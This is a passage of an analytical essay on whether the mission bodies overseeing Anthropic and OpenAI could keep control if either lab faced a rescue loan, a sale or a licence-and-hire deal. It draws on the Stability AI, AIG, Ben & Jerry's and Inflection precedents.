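The FTX case is a poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic went bankrupt. FTX was the debtor, and its Anthropic shares were one of its assets. The court had no reason to interfere with Anthropic's charter, board or trust, and Anthropic neither received the proceeds from the share sale nor lost anything it owned. Buyers were also keen because Anthropic was growing fast and investors badly wanted AI stock.

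If Anthropic went bankrupt, a Chapter 11 plan would have to bar the reorganised company from issuing nonvoting stock. A buyer that wanted only the models, computing contracts and customers could try to buy them directly from Anthropic without acquiring any of its shares, including the class held by the trust.

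## Testing the structures against an emergency loan or investment

An emergency loan is a contract between the rescuer and the company, so the lab's board signs it and the mission body usually doesn't. A rescuer can therefore get much of what it wants without the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or the OpenAI Foundation.

### What a rescuer can ask for

Six terms are common in rescues. The table assumes that neither lab's charter contains vetoes beyond those already described.

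| Term | Who must agree at Anthropic | Who must agree at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Security over assets | The board | The board |
| Limits on spending | The board | The board |
| Board seats | The trustees for four seats, and in practice the founders for three | The Foundation for every seat |
| A new chief executive | The board | The board |
| Conversion of the loan into shares | The board, up to the charter's limit on new shares | The Foundation if the shares vote on directors, otherwise the board |
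| The mission body gives up powers | The trustees, unless an override or a merger goes around them | The Foundation's board, after notice to the attorneys general |

The mission bodies can still oppose a loan through the directors they appoint, but each body must learn of the loan before the directors sign it.

Lenders usually ask for collateral first. Labs rent most of their computers, so they have fewer machines to pledge than their spending suggests. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, counts $161.2 billion of equipment leases from the chip maker Broadcom alone. Labs own their model files, code and customer contracts, and a lender would probably want all of them. Anthropic's September charter entitled the trust to advance notice before the company transferred a sufficiently capable model, but it is unclear whether pledging a model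 as collateral would count as a transfer.

Spending limits look more routine. Lenders to distressed companies often require a 13-week cash budget, which the company may exceed only by a small margin. If the budget allotted $40 million a month to safety testing and the directors wanted to spend $70 million because a new model had behaved strangely in early tests, they would need the lender's permission to spend the other $30 million.

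A rescuer would find it harder to get its own directors, although Anthropic's founders could offer it up to three seats without asking the trustees. At either company, appointing a nonvoting observer or a new chief executive requires only the board's consent. A mission body might even welcome a new chief executive if it blamed the current one for the crisis.

Rescuers often want the right to convert their loan into shares so they profit if the company recovers. Nasdaq's rules normally require a shareholder vote before a listed company sells 20% or more of its stock below the market price. But a company can get an exemption if waiting for the vote would seriously endanger its finances. At OpenAI, a rescuer in a hurry would probably take nonvoting shares and put its other demands in the loan agreement.

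A rescuer cannot force the trustees or the Foundation to sign away their powers, but it can withhold the money until they do. They would then have to decide the mission body's future knowing that next week's wages depended on their decision.

### Why refusing is so expensive

Staff will put up with a falling share price for longer than a missed payday. Good AI researchers can find another job in days. Directors can also be personally liable under California law if they cause certain wage violations, but they face almost no risk of damages for neglecting a company's public benefit.

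Losing computing power would be worse, because a lab's models can't serve paying customers without it. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a month. Anthropic will pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity Anthropic ordered, which Anthropic expected in December.

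Anthropic must spend minimum amounts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon "regardless of actual usage", so it could not cut its orders below those amounts, as a company in trouble normally would. It can end those agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contracts on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, which would let Anthropic cut its costs but also let SpaceXAI withdraw.

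Anthropic is nowhere near missing payroll. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand when the company filed for its share offering, which then raised much more. But Zinner puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Because Anthropic orders capacity well before it expects to use it, it would still have to pay those bills if revenue fell far short of its forecasts.

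Anthropic already has a large line of emergency credit. Under an agreement that took effect in March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent on its chips. Rijo found that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", presumably while it is breaking a term of the deal. Interest compounds quarterly. If Anthropic issued $10 billion of notes and paid nothing for three years, it would owe about $13.1 billion at the lower rate and $14.7 billion at the higher one.

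The agreement forbids Broadcom from paying out any of the money in cash, so Anthropic could have billions of dollars of unused credit and still be unable to pay its staff. It would need a second rescuer to provide the cash, and that rescuer could use Anthropic's need to bargain for better terms.

### Suppliers who own shares

An outside lender can only threaten to withhold its money, but a cloud company that supplies the lab can also suspend service if the lab stops paying. If the cloud company owns shares in the lab, it has a second reason to dictate how the rescue works. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply cloud services to Anthropic and have invested in it.

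Amazon also has leverage as a lender. When its remaining convertible notes mature, it can recover the debt by "set-off", deducting it from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Suppose $5 billion of notes came due while Amazon owed Anthropic $3 billion under those agreements, and Anthropic was counting on that $3 billion for wages. Amazon could keep the $3 billion and still claim the other $2 billion.

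Amazon and Google can also waive the ownership limits that stop their notes from converting into shares. Each can therefore convert more of its notes when the shares look valuable, or leave the limit in place and remain a creditor when they don't.

A supplier that is also a shareholder can have conflicting interests. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion in June, according to *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026). Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is $110 billion over almost ten years, so at that valuation Amazon has more to lose as a shareholder than as a supplier. It would have good reason to lend and to accept late payment. If the shares lost 95% of their value, the stake would be worth about $9.5 billion, and Amazon would probably bargain more like a creditor. A mission body could do little about this, because Amazon would be relying on contracts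 that the board signed years earlier.

### The rescue of Stability AI

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, went through a rescue of this kind in June 2024. In the first quarter of that year it took in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million, according to press reports summarised in The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*. It also owed nearly $100 million to cloud providers. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, had resigned in March.

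Stability AI (2024) announced an investment from a group that included the venture firms Greycroft and Coatue, former Facebook president Sean Parker and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. SiliconANGLE (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, put the undisclosed amount at $80 million. The investors also reportedly persuaded suppliers to forgive more than $100 million of debt and release the company from $300 million of future obligations. The suppliers gave up about five times as much as the investors put in, although much of that was future business for which they might never have been paid.

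The investors took control immediately. Prem Akkaraju, one of the investors, replaced the two co-chief executives who had run the company since March, and Parker became executive chairman. Data Phoenix's *Stability AI secured a much-needed investment and appointed Prem Akkaraju as CEO* names two other directors, who were partners at Greycroft and Coatue. The investors' law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson, wrote in *Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024) that the deal would bring "new leadership and control".

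When he resigned, Mostaque wrote that his shares carried a majority of the votes and full control of the board. That control had not helped him find the money to pay the cloud bills, and three months after he resigned, other people were running the company.

The rescue seems to have worked commercially. By December, Akkaraju had told Fortune (2024) that the company had "no debt". In an August 2026 release, Stability AI described an "artist-centric approach" and listed Electronic Arts, Universal Music and Warner Music among its partners. This was a big change from the free, downloadable models that had made it famous.

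Stability AI had no trust or nonprofit whose consent the investors needed, so the case shows more about the pressure a mission body would face than about whether it could resist. The sums were also tiny by current standards. Cloud companies could write off $100 million without much difficulty, but even the smallest of Anthropic's three cloud minimums is tens of billions of dollars.

### The rescue of AIG

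A government that makes an emergency loan can demand equity and a new chief executive. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG), which was on the brink of bankruptcy. This was the largest such loan up to that time, according to *Starr International Company v. US* (Prost and Wallach, 2017). The US government received 79.9% of AIG's equity in return, and it also had the chief executive replaced.

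AIG's common shareholders did not vote on the loan or on the government's stake. The board approved both, acting under duress according to Midpage's case digest, *Starr International Company v. United States*. AIG issued the stake as voting preferred stock that could later convert into common shares. The stock went into a trust for the benefit of the US Treasury.

Conversion was harder, because AIG's charter did not allow enough common shares. In June 2009 the shareholders approved a reverse split, which exchanged every 20 issued shares for one but left the charter's limit unchanged. For example, if a company may issue 5 billion shares and has issued 3 billion, a rescuer would need 11.9 billion new shares to own 79.9%, far over the limit. After a one-for-twenty split, 150 million shares would be outstanding and the rescuer would need only 596 million.

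Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued in 2011. According to the law firm Mintz (2017), Starr alleged that the government had engineered the split to avoid a vote in which shareholders could have blocked the conversion. Starr also argued that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take equity in exchange for a loan.

In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (2015), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims agreed with the second argument but awarded nothing, because the shares would probably have been worthless without the loan. In 2017 the appeals court threw out that ruling, holding that the right to challenge the government's stake belonged to AIG. AIG had chosen not to sue, according to Insurance Journal's *Court Denies Shareholder Claim Against AIG Bailout Case Led by Starr’s Greenberg* (2017). The appeals court also upheld the rejection of Starr's claims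 about the split. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, more than five years after the government had sold its last shares at a large gain.

The same stake in ordinary shares would give less control at either AI lab, because holders of special shares largely choose each lab's board. A government that wanted AIG-style control would have to write it into the loan terms or get the mission body to cede control.

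A mission body might do better in court than Starr did, because losing the right to appoint directors would injure it directly. The body would still have to explain what that right was worth if the lab would otherwise have closed.

### Government support for AI companies

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, set off a public argument in November 2025 by suggesting that a federal "backstop" could help finance data centres. She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one, and Sam Altman wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, promised no federal bailout for AI, reasoning that if one leading American lab failed, others would take its place.

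Since then the discussion has moved towards government ownership. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on the possibility in June. The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a hostile campaign letter, says that OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits and loans and proposed giving the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company. It quotes Trump calling such stakes "a beautiful thing".

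The idea has opponents on the right and the left. In a conservative magazine, Kyrylenko's *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (2026) objects that it would concentrate more power in Washington. On the left, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (2026) argues that a bill before Congress already contains giveaways to AI companies.

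Tax credits and easier permits would help a lab without changing who governs it, but a government loan to one lab, or a stake in it, could change its governance a lot. The Federal Reserve could not simply repeat the AIG deal, because since 2010 the law has limited its emergency loans to programmes open to many borrowers and barred loans to insolvent ones. The government would need a new law or some other lending programme, and a lab with a few months of cash might run out before either was in place.

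### Would a government keep the mission body?

A government that rescues a lab has some reason to keep its independent trustees, because officials will be accused of running the lab and can point to the trustees in response. The AIG trust had three trustees who were not government employees. But they held the shares for the Treasury, while Anthropic's trustees are supposed to serve humanity in general, and those two duties could conflict over something like a military contract.

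A government might also want its money back quickly and so favour releasing profitable models. Or it might think that elected officials have a better claim to control a powerful technology than four trustees who choose their own successors. That is a serious argument, and a mission body would struggle to answer it while asking for public money.

Two deals from 2025 suggest other ways to structure a government rescue. The US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel without a board seat, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government took a "golden share" with vetoes over decisions such as moving the headquarters. A rescue of an AI lab would probably look more like the second deal, in that the mission body would stay in place and the government would hold vetoes alongside it. Removing the Foundation would involve the attorneys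 general of two states, whom the federal government does not control. Officials might also get everything they wanted from a veto over model releases or foreign customers.

### Loan terms that move control

Whoever the rescuer is, an unchanged charter doesn't prove that the mission body is still in charge. Any of these terms in the loan agreement would be a warning sign, and several together would mean that the rescuer had effectively taken over:

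- The rescuer must approve the budget, including spending on safety testing.
- The company defaults if anyone replaces the chief executive or most of the directors.
- The loan falls due every 60 or 90 days, and only the rescuer can extend it.
- The money comes in instalments that depend on revenue or on model release dates.
- Customers pay into a bank account that the rescuer controls.
- The company must employ a restructuring officer of the rescuer's choosing, whom the board can't dismiss.
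- A minor breach lets the rescuer take or use the model files.
- The company can't borrow elsewhere, even to repay the rescuer.

The clause that makes replacing directors a default is the most direct threat to a mission body. If OpenAI owed $20 billion under such a clause, the Foundation could still appoint a new board, but that board would first have to find the money to repay the debt. Lawyers call such a clause a proxy put, and Delaware judges dislike it. In 2013 one of them barred the directors of SandRidge Energy, an oil and gas company, from campaigning against rival board candidates until they approved those candidates, which would prevent a default under the company's proxy put. A judge might be more tolerant if a lender had insisted on the clause as a condition of rescuing the company.

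Outsiders may not see these terms. Anthropic is now a listed company, so it must disclose an important loan within four business days. It can still black out details that it considers confidential and immaterial, as it did with Google's revenue targets. OpenAI generally doesn't have to publish its loan agreements while it remains private.

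## Testing the structures against a sale of the whole company

If nobody will lend on terms the board can accept, a lab may have to sell itself. A loan leaves the mission body's shares in place, but a sale of the whole company normally cancels them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or the OpenAI Foundation could then no longer appoint directors, and its influence would depend on what the buyer promised in the sale contract.

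### Who has to approve a merger

Buyers of a whole company generally use a merger. The buyer creates a shell company, which merges into the lab. The lab's old shares turn into a right to cash, and the buyer's shares in the shell become the only shares in the lab. The lab remains the same legal entity, so it usually keeps its contracts. Shareholders who voted against the deal lose their shares too.

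Like any Delaware merger, the deal needs approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the voting stock. It needs a separate vote of each class only if the charter grants one.

A few words in a charter can secure that separate vote. Avatex, a Delaware company, planned to merge into its shell subsidiary, Xetava. The merger would have turned Avatex's preferred shares into common stock. The charter gave preferred shareholders a vote on harmful changes to their rights "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and in 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court held that those words entitled them to vote on the merger. In 1989, preferred shareholders in Warner Communications had lost a similar case because their charter didn't mention mergers.

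| Approval | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Board | A majority of the directors; the LTBT elects four of the seven | A majority of the directors; the Foundation appoints all of them |
| Shareholders | A majority of the general vote; the founders' share has 50.1% | A majority of the voting stock |
| The mission body itself | None, unless the new charter or a related agreement requires it | The Foundation's prior written approval |
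| State attorneys general | None | No approval, but advance notice to California and Delaware |

According to Anthropic, the trust's Class T share has no general vote, so the trust can oppose a merger only through its four directors. The sale can go ahead if one of them sides with the founders' three directors. The trust's directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so one who honestly believes that a sale is the company's best chance may vote for it even if the trustees disagree.

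Anthropic's founders have a veto because their single share carries a majority of the general vote, as Lichtenberg notes. A buyer who bypassed the board and bought every Class A share directly from the public would still have only 49.9% of the general vote and no power over the trust's four board seats. Nobody is likely to buy the whole of Anthropic without the founders' agreement.

The OpenAI Foundation has its own legal power to veto a sale, although the overlap between its board and the company's makes a refusal less likely. It also has a strong financial reason to allow a sale, because it would be one of the sellers. If a buyer paid $50 billion for OpenAI's shares, a 22% stake would bring the Foundation $11 billion. In a sale of Anthropic, the trustees would get nothing for their share, which has no economic rights.

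Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) explains that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no duty to put price first, so either company's directors may turn down the highest bid. That helps only if there are at least two bids. Other technology companies are the most able to pay for a large AI lab, and US competition law generally makes the parties to a big merger wait at least 30 days before closing. A lab with little cash might need a loan from the buyer to get through the wait, and would then owe money to the company it was still negotiating with.

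### What a sole owner can change the next day

After closing, the buyer is the only shareholder, so it can replace every director by written consent. The new board can then propose a charter without the public benefit provisions, and the buyer can approve it the same day. Alternatively, the merger agreement can include a new charter that takes effect at closing.

A buyer might keep PBC status because it looks good and imposes little burden. The directors would still have a legal duty to weigh the public benefit, but only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and the buyer would be the only shareholder. The buyer would also have hired the directors and could fire them.

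The LTBT could continue to exist as a trust, but it would have no shares in the lab to vote. The Foundation would still be a charity supervised by the attorneys general, and it would have whatever money it received for its shares. But its vetoes apply only while it holds Class N stock.

A new owner can't cancel the lab's contracts so easily. Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments to cloud companies, and Microsoft would still have its licence to OpenAI's models. A mission body that wants influence after a sale therefore needs a contract too, preferably one it can enforce itself. The best-known attempt to write such a contract was in the sale of Ben & Jerry's to Unilever.

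### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. They kept control through special voting shares after the company went public in 1984. By 1999 the business was doing poorly and its stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 and became its sole shareholder.

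To win the deal, Unilever accepted a board it couldn't control. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever appointed two of the eleven directors, including the chief executive. The other nine were independent "Class I" directors, who chose their own successors. Unilever could remove them only if a majority of them asked it to.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and brand integrity. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of directors reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. It also divided up the company's charitable giving, including payments to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which reached about $5 million a year by 2025.

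Unilever kept everything else. It controlled finance and operations, and it appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two directors. The chief executive ran the company without the board's prior approval and had authority over all the staff. So the directors could object to an advertisement or a licence, but they had no employees of their own and no budget that Unilever didn't supply.

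The agreement had no end date. Ronald Soiefer, a Unilever lawyer at the time, thought this set it apart from other purchases of socially responsible companies, and said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The quotation comes from *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and the independent directors filed in their current lawsuit.

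For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that the closure would violate the social mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. The directors also opposed cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. They sometimes considered suing Unilever but didn't do so until 2022.

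### The Israel licence

The arrangement broke down over sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It said that selling in the occupied territories was inconsistent with its values.

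The announcement showed how the agreement had divided power. The Unilever-appointed chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement" against the board's wishes, and the board then sent NBC a separate statement disowning it. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so Fried and Reiter argue that the company could leave the West Bank only by leaving Israel altogether.

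Unilever bore many of the consequences. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and Fortune puts the total at almost $1 billion. Zinger sued, as did some Unilever investors, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring the rights he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued on 5 July, after the transfer had closed. In December Unilever settled with the board. Zinger kept his rights, and Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million to human rights groups. Unilever later agreed to pay another $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers.

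That peace lasted less than two years. The chair of the board, Anuradha Mittal, chose groups to receive the donations, and Unilever refused to consent. An arbitrator found in March 2024 that Unilever's first refusal was reasonable. In November the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had also blocked statements about Gaza. They later added claims that it had suppressed criticism of President Trump and had forced out a chief executive, Dave Stever, who cooperated with them. Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

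### How the board lost its seats

In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new listed company, Magnum, which became the owner of Ben & Jerry's. According to the brief, Magnum had told investors that Ben & Jerry's governance would not change as a result. Within days of the separation, Magnum amended the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. That disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two company appointees.

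In 2000, Unilever promised not to remove independent directors unless a majority of them requested it. The directors argue that disqualifying people is another way of removing them. The companies say the disqualifications were a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

On 21 August 2026, US District Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that the dismissed claims included accusations that Unilever had tried to dismantle the board and block its political statements. Castel held that the merger agreement did not let the directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue their claims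 over missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their experience in fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. Cohen objected that the company had appointed them improperly. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports a spokesperson's answer that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance its merger agreement required.

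The company also plans to replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. In July the foundation had warned that it might not be able to keep operating without its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing money (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). In September Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct as chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and alleges that they set out to discredit a supporter of Palestinian rights.

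Ben & Jerry's therefore still has an independent board, but no one who sat on it before the separation chose its new members. The surviving claims could change that, but the former directors have already been off the board for most of a year.

### Too much power

Fried and Reiter argue that bodies like the LTBT may do too much as well as too little. Critics usually worry that they will do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter call the members "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors, answer only to themselves, and gain nothing personally if the mission succeeds. Such a board may hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what it wanted. They call this outcome "double trouble", and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

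In their account, the ice cream company's directors damaged Unilever and made the Israeli sales permanent, whereas leaving the licence alone would have kept Zinger only a licensee. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023, which nearly wiped out the investors. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Their paper recommends an Anthropic-style override to limit the danger. They also doubt that guardians at one or two labs would do society much good, since competitors would take up any profitable work those labs refused.

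Some of the evidence for harm to investors is weaker than it first appears. Fried and Reiter point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value around the time of the announcement, but they acknowledge that the company also released disappointing results around then. The headline of the news article they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, but the Reuters headline they cite links it to a debacle involving the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The lawsuits and the pension funds' sales are much easier to trace to the board.

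Their argument about the mission is stronger. The company's founding documents described a "nonpartisan" social mission, and its listed priorities concerned things like sustainability, charity and farming. They argue that a boycott over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell well outside that mission, though the directors disagreed. An AI lab's purpose of benefiting humanity is far broader than that list, so a buyer would have even more reason to fear that a mission board might extend its reach.

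Fried and Reiter found only three firms that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests, and one of them, Anthropic, has had no such crisis. They excluded companies such as Patagonia, which has no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation has aims close to those of its shareholders. They concede that guardians might work well elsewhere, as they did for two decades at Ben & Jerry's. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes, but doesn't say for which side. This doesn't justify dismissing the paper, but it is a reason to check its account against the other side's.

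### Too little power

The former directors argue nearly the opposite in their brief. They say the board failed because its owner controlled the money and the management, and eventually rewrote the rules for board membership. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

Unilever allegedly put pressure on Stever, the chief executive, first. According to the brief, Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business and now leads Magnum, told him in 2024, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to fire him if the directors didn't change. Stever's performance review reportedly criticised him for giving in to them too often. If that is accurate, the directors were relying on a manager who could lose his job for cooperating with them.

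The other source of pressure was money. According to the brief, Unilever demanded the first audit of the foundation in 24 years while the directors were suing Unilever, then withheld most of a scheduled payment until the audit was over. It also allegedly threatened future funding unless Mittal left the foundation's board. Unilever said at the time that it acted because the trustees had resisted basic oversight. A parent company may have good reasons to audit a charity it funds, but the foundation could hardly plan its work around money that might stop during a dispute.

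Both accounts can be right, because Fried and Reiter explain why an owner would want to remove such a board and the directors explain how an owner could do it. The directors' account fits the ending better, because a board that could not be removed would not have lost all its independent members within weeks. Fried and Reiter anticipate this point and reply that the legality of the removals is still in dispute, and that everyone behaved for more than four years as if the directors were secure.

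It is also hard to blame the directors alone for Zinger's permanent rights, because Unilever chose to grant them. The directors had formal power over licensing, but they could not stop a transfer that Unilever completed before they reached court.

### What a lab could get in a hurried sale

Ben & Jerry's was solvent when Unilever bought it in 2000. Its stock had fallen, but its founders held enough votes to refuse a sale, and several buyers were interested, so Unilever had to offer something its rivals didn't. A lab with four months of cash and one bidder would be in a much weaker position. The Ben & Jerry's agreement is therefore close to the best a mission body could hope for, and the independent directors still lost their seats.

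If Fried and Reiter are right, a sensible buyer would reject permanent guardians or pay less for the lab because of them. It might offer to keep the LTBT on condition that shareholders could end it by a large majority. A threshold of 85% is hard to reach when thousands of investors hold the stock, but it would not protect the trust after a sale because a sole owner would have all the votes.

If the directors are right, the number of seats the mission body gets matters less than what the owner could do to the people who hold them. The contract would need to let the body sue in its own name. Fried and Reiter note that the 2000 merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to court orders preventing breaches. But Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's, and Castel has now held that the independent directors can't sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf.

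The contract should also stop the owner from changing the bylaws or the eligibility rules without the body's consent, and it should bind anyone who later buys the lab. Naming specific decisions would help. A right to halt the release of a model that fails an agreed safety test is easier to enforce than "primary responsibility" for a mission, and it gives the buyer less to fear.

Funding for safety oversight is most secure if the buyer pays it at closing. If the buyer only promises annual payments, it can stop them during a dispute. Suppose an independent safety board with its own researchers costs $60 million a year. Putting ten years of funding into a separate account would cost $600 million, or 6% of a $10 billion sale price. Shareholders in a healthy company might accept that, but in a distressed sale the money may come out of what creditors receive, and they would probably object.

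A lab's board could also face its first serious fight much sooner than Ben & Jerry's directors did. Unilever could sell ice cream for twenty years and rarely need to overrule them. The new owner of a lab might want to release a model within a few months to recover its money and keep up with competitors.

The OpenAI Foundation would be better placed than the LTBT to enforce a buyer's promises. It could refuse to approve the sale until the promises were in writing, and it could use its share of the price to pay for lawyers and its own safety staff. The LTBT would have to rely on its four directors to insist on similar terms before the vote. It would receive no money from the sale, so it would need someone else to pay for any lawsuit afterward.

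## Testing the structures against a deal that takes only staff and technology

In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company licenses a lab's technology and employs its key people. This can give the company most of what makes the lab valuable and, unlike a merger, does not cancel the mission body's shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or the OpenAI Foundation would still choose the same directors under the same charter, but the lab might have few researchers left.

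### How the deal works

The lab licenses its models and code to the buyer, usually on a nonexclusive basis, so it still owns the technology and may license it to others. The buyer offers jobs to the lab's leaders and researchers, who resign and sign new contracts. The buyer also pays the lab a fee, and the lab passes some of that money to its investors through dividends or share buybacks. The lab keeps its charter, its debts and any employees who do not move.

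*The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) argues that the fee mainly buys off investors who might otherwise sue the founders and the board. When Google licensed the technology of the chatbot company Character.AI, people working on AI at Google told the Wall Street Journal they didn't know what Google would do with it. In a merger, every holder of the same class of shares gets the same price, whereas in these deals much of the money goes to the people the buyer hires.

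The deal is fast because the parties have no merger agreement to negotiate and, so far, buyers have not waited for competition regulators. According to research Hutchinson cites, significant US merger investigations last nearly a year on average, far longer than a lab with four months of cash could last.

A buyer that only hires a lab's staff also avoids the lab's bills, such as the long-term computing commitments that a company would take on if it bought Anthropic outright. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that a buyer that mainly wants staff may take few or no assets and leave the old company to wind itself down or file for bankruptcy. It advises companies to check their loan agreements first, because lenders may have to consent. Lenders may therefore be able to block a deal that the mission body cannot.

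### Whether shareholders get a vote

The companies in a licence-and-hire deal do not merge, so Delaware's requirement for a shareholder vote on mergers does not apply. Shareholders could still claim a vote under section 271 of the Delaware Code (*Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*). It requires approval from a majority of the voting stock when a company decides to "sell, lease or exchange all or substantially all of its property and assets". A nonexclusive licence is not obviously a sale, lease or exchange, and employees are not the company's property.

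Whether a sale covers "substantially all" of a company's assets depends on more than the percentage sold. In *What Constitutes a Sale of “All or Substantially All” of a Company’s Assets*, Weinstein, Banks and Tannenbaum (2023) discuss the cybersecurity company Mandiant, which sold a division that had brought in 57% of its 2020 revenue. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that Mandiant's shareholders had no right to vote on the sale, because the company was still in cybersecurity and had earned about $122 million of revenue in the following quarter. In 1981 the same court had reached the opposite result for a maker of steel drums that sold 51% of its assets and planned to make plastic drums instead. Weinstein and colleagues put particular weight on whether the company still has a viable business.

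Judges also look at the purpose stated in the charter and the business the company actually conducts, according to Faegre Drinker's *Is a Stockholder Vote Necessary?* (2022). Shareholders of an AI lab could therefore reasonably argue that the licence and the hiring were one transaction that left no viable business. Anthropic's stated purpose, for example, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, and it could do little of that without researchers.

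The lab would answer that it still owned its models and that its staff had resigned by choice. In all the cases Weinstein and colleagues compare, the company actually sold businesses, so the lab would probably win if the licence were nonexclusive. Its argument would be weaker if the licence were exclusive and permanent, or if the lab also promised to stop developing models.

Even a court-ordered vote might not help the mission body. At Anthropic, the founders would control the result, and they would probably be among the staff the buyer wanted to hire.

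The OpenAI Foundation's veto over sales might not help either. Hutchinson notes that licence-and-hire deals usually don't trigger the standard investor vetoes on a sale. Wider wording might help, such as that in Stream TV's charter, which the Delaware courts enforced in 2022 and which covered any "other disposition" of substantially all the company's "assets or intellectual property". But even this wording might not cover a nonexclusive licence, so a mission body that wanted a veto over such licences would need a charter clause that named them.

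### Inflection and Microsoft

Inflection AI was a public benefit corporation (PBC) when Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded it two years earlier. *An Inflection point* (Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, 2023) gave the company's purpose as using AI to improve human well-being and productivity, while "working for the common good" and benefiting current and future generations. It also described PBC status as "a modest step in the right direction".

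Inflection trained its own models and offered a free chatbot, Pi, designed as a supportive companion. It had raised more than $1.5 billion, including $1.3 billion nine months before the deal, so it probably lacked customers more than cash. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later found that Pi had a very small share of British chatbot traffic and had struggled to keep its users.

The CMA set out the terms in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). It cites a letter of intent dated 1 March, and Microsoft announced the deal on 19 March. There were five parts:

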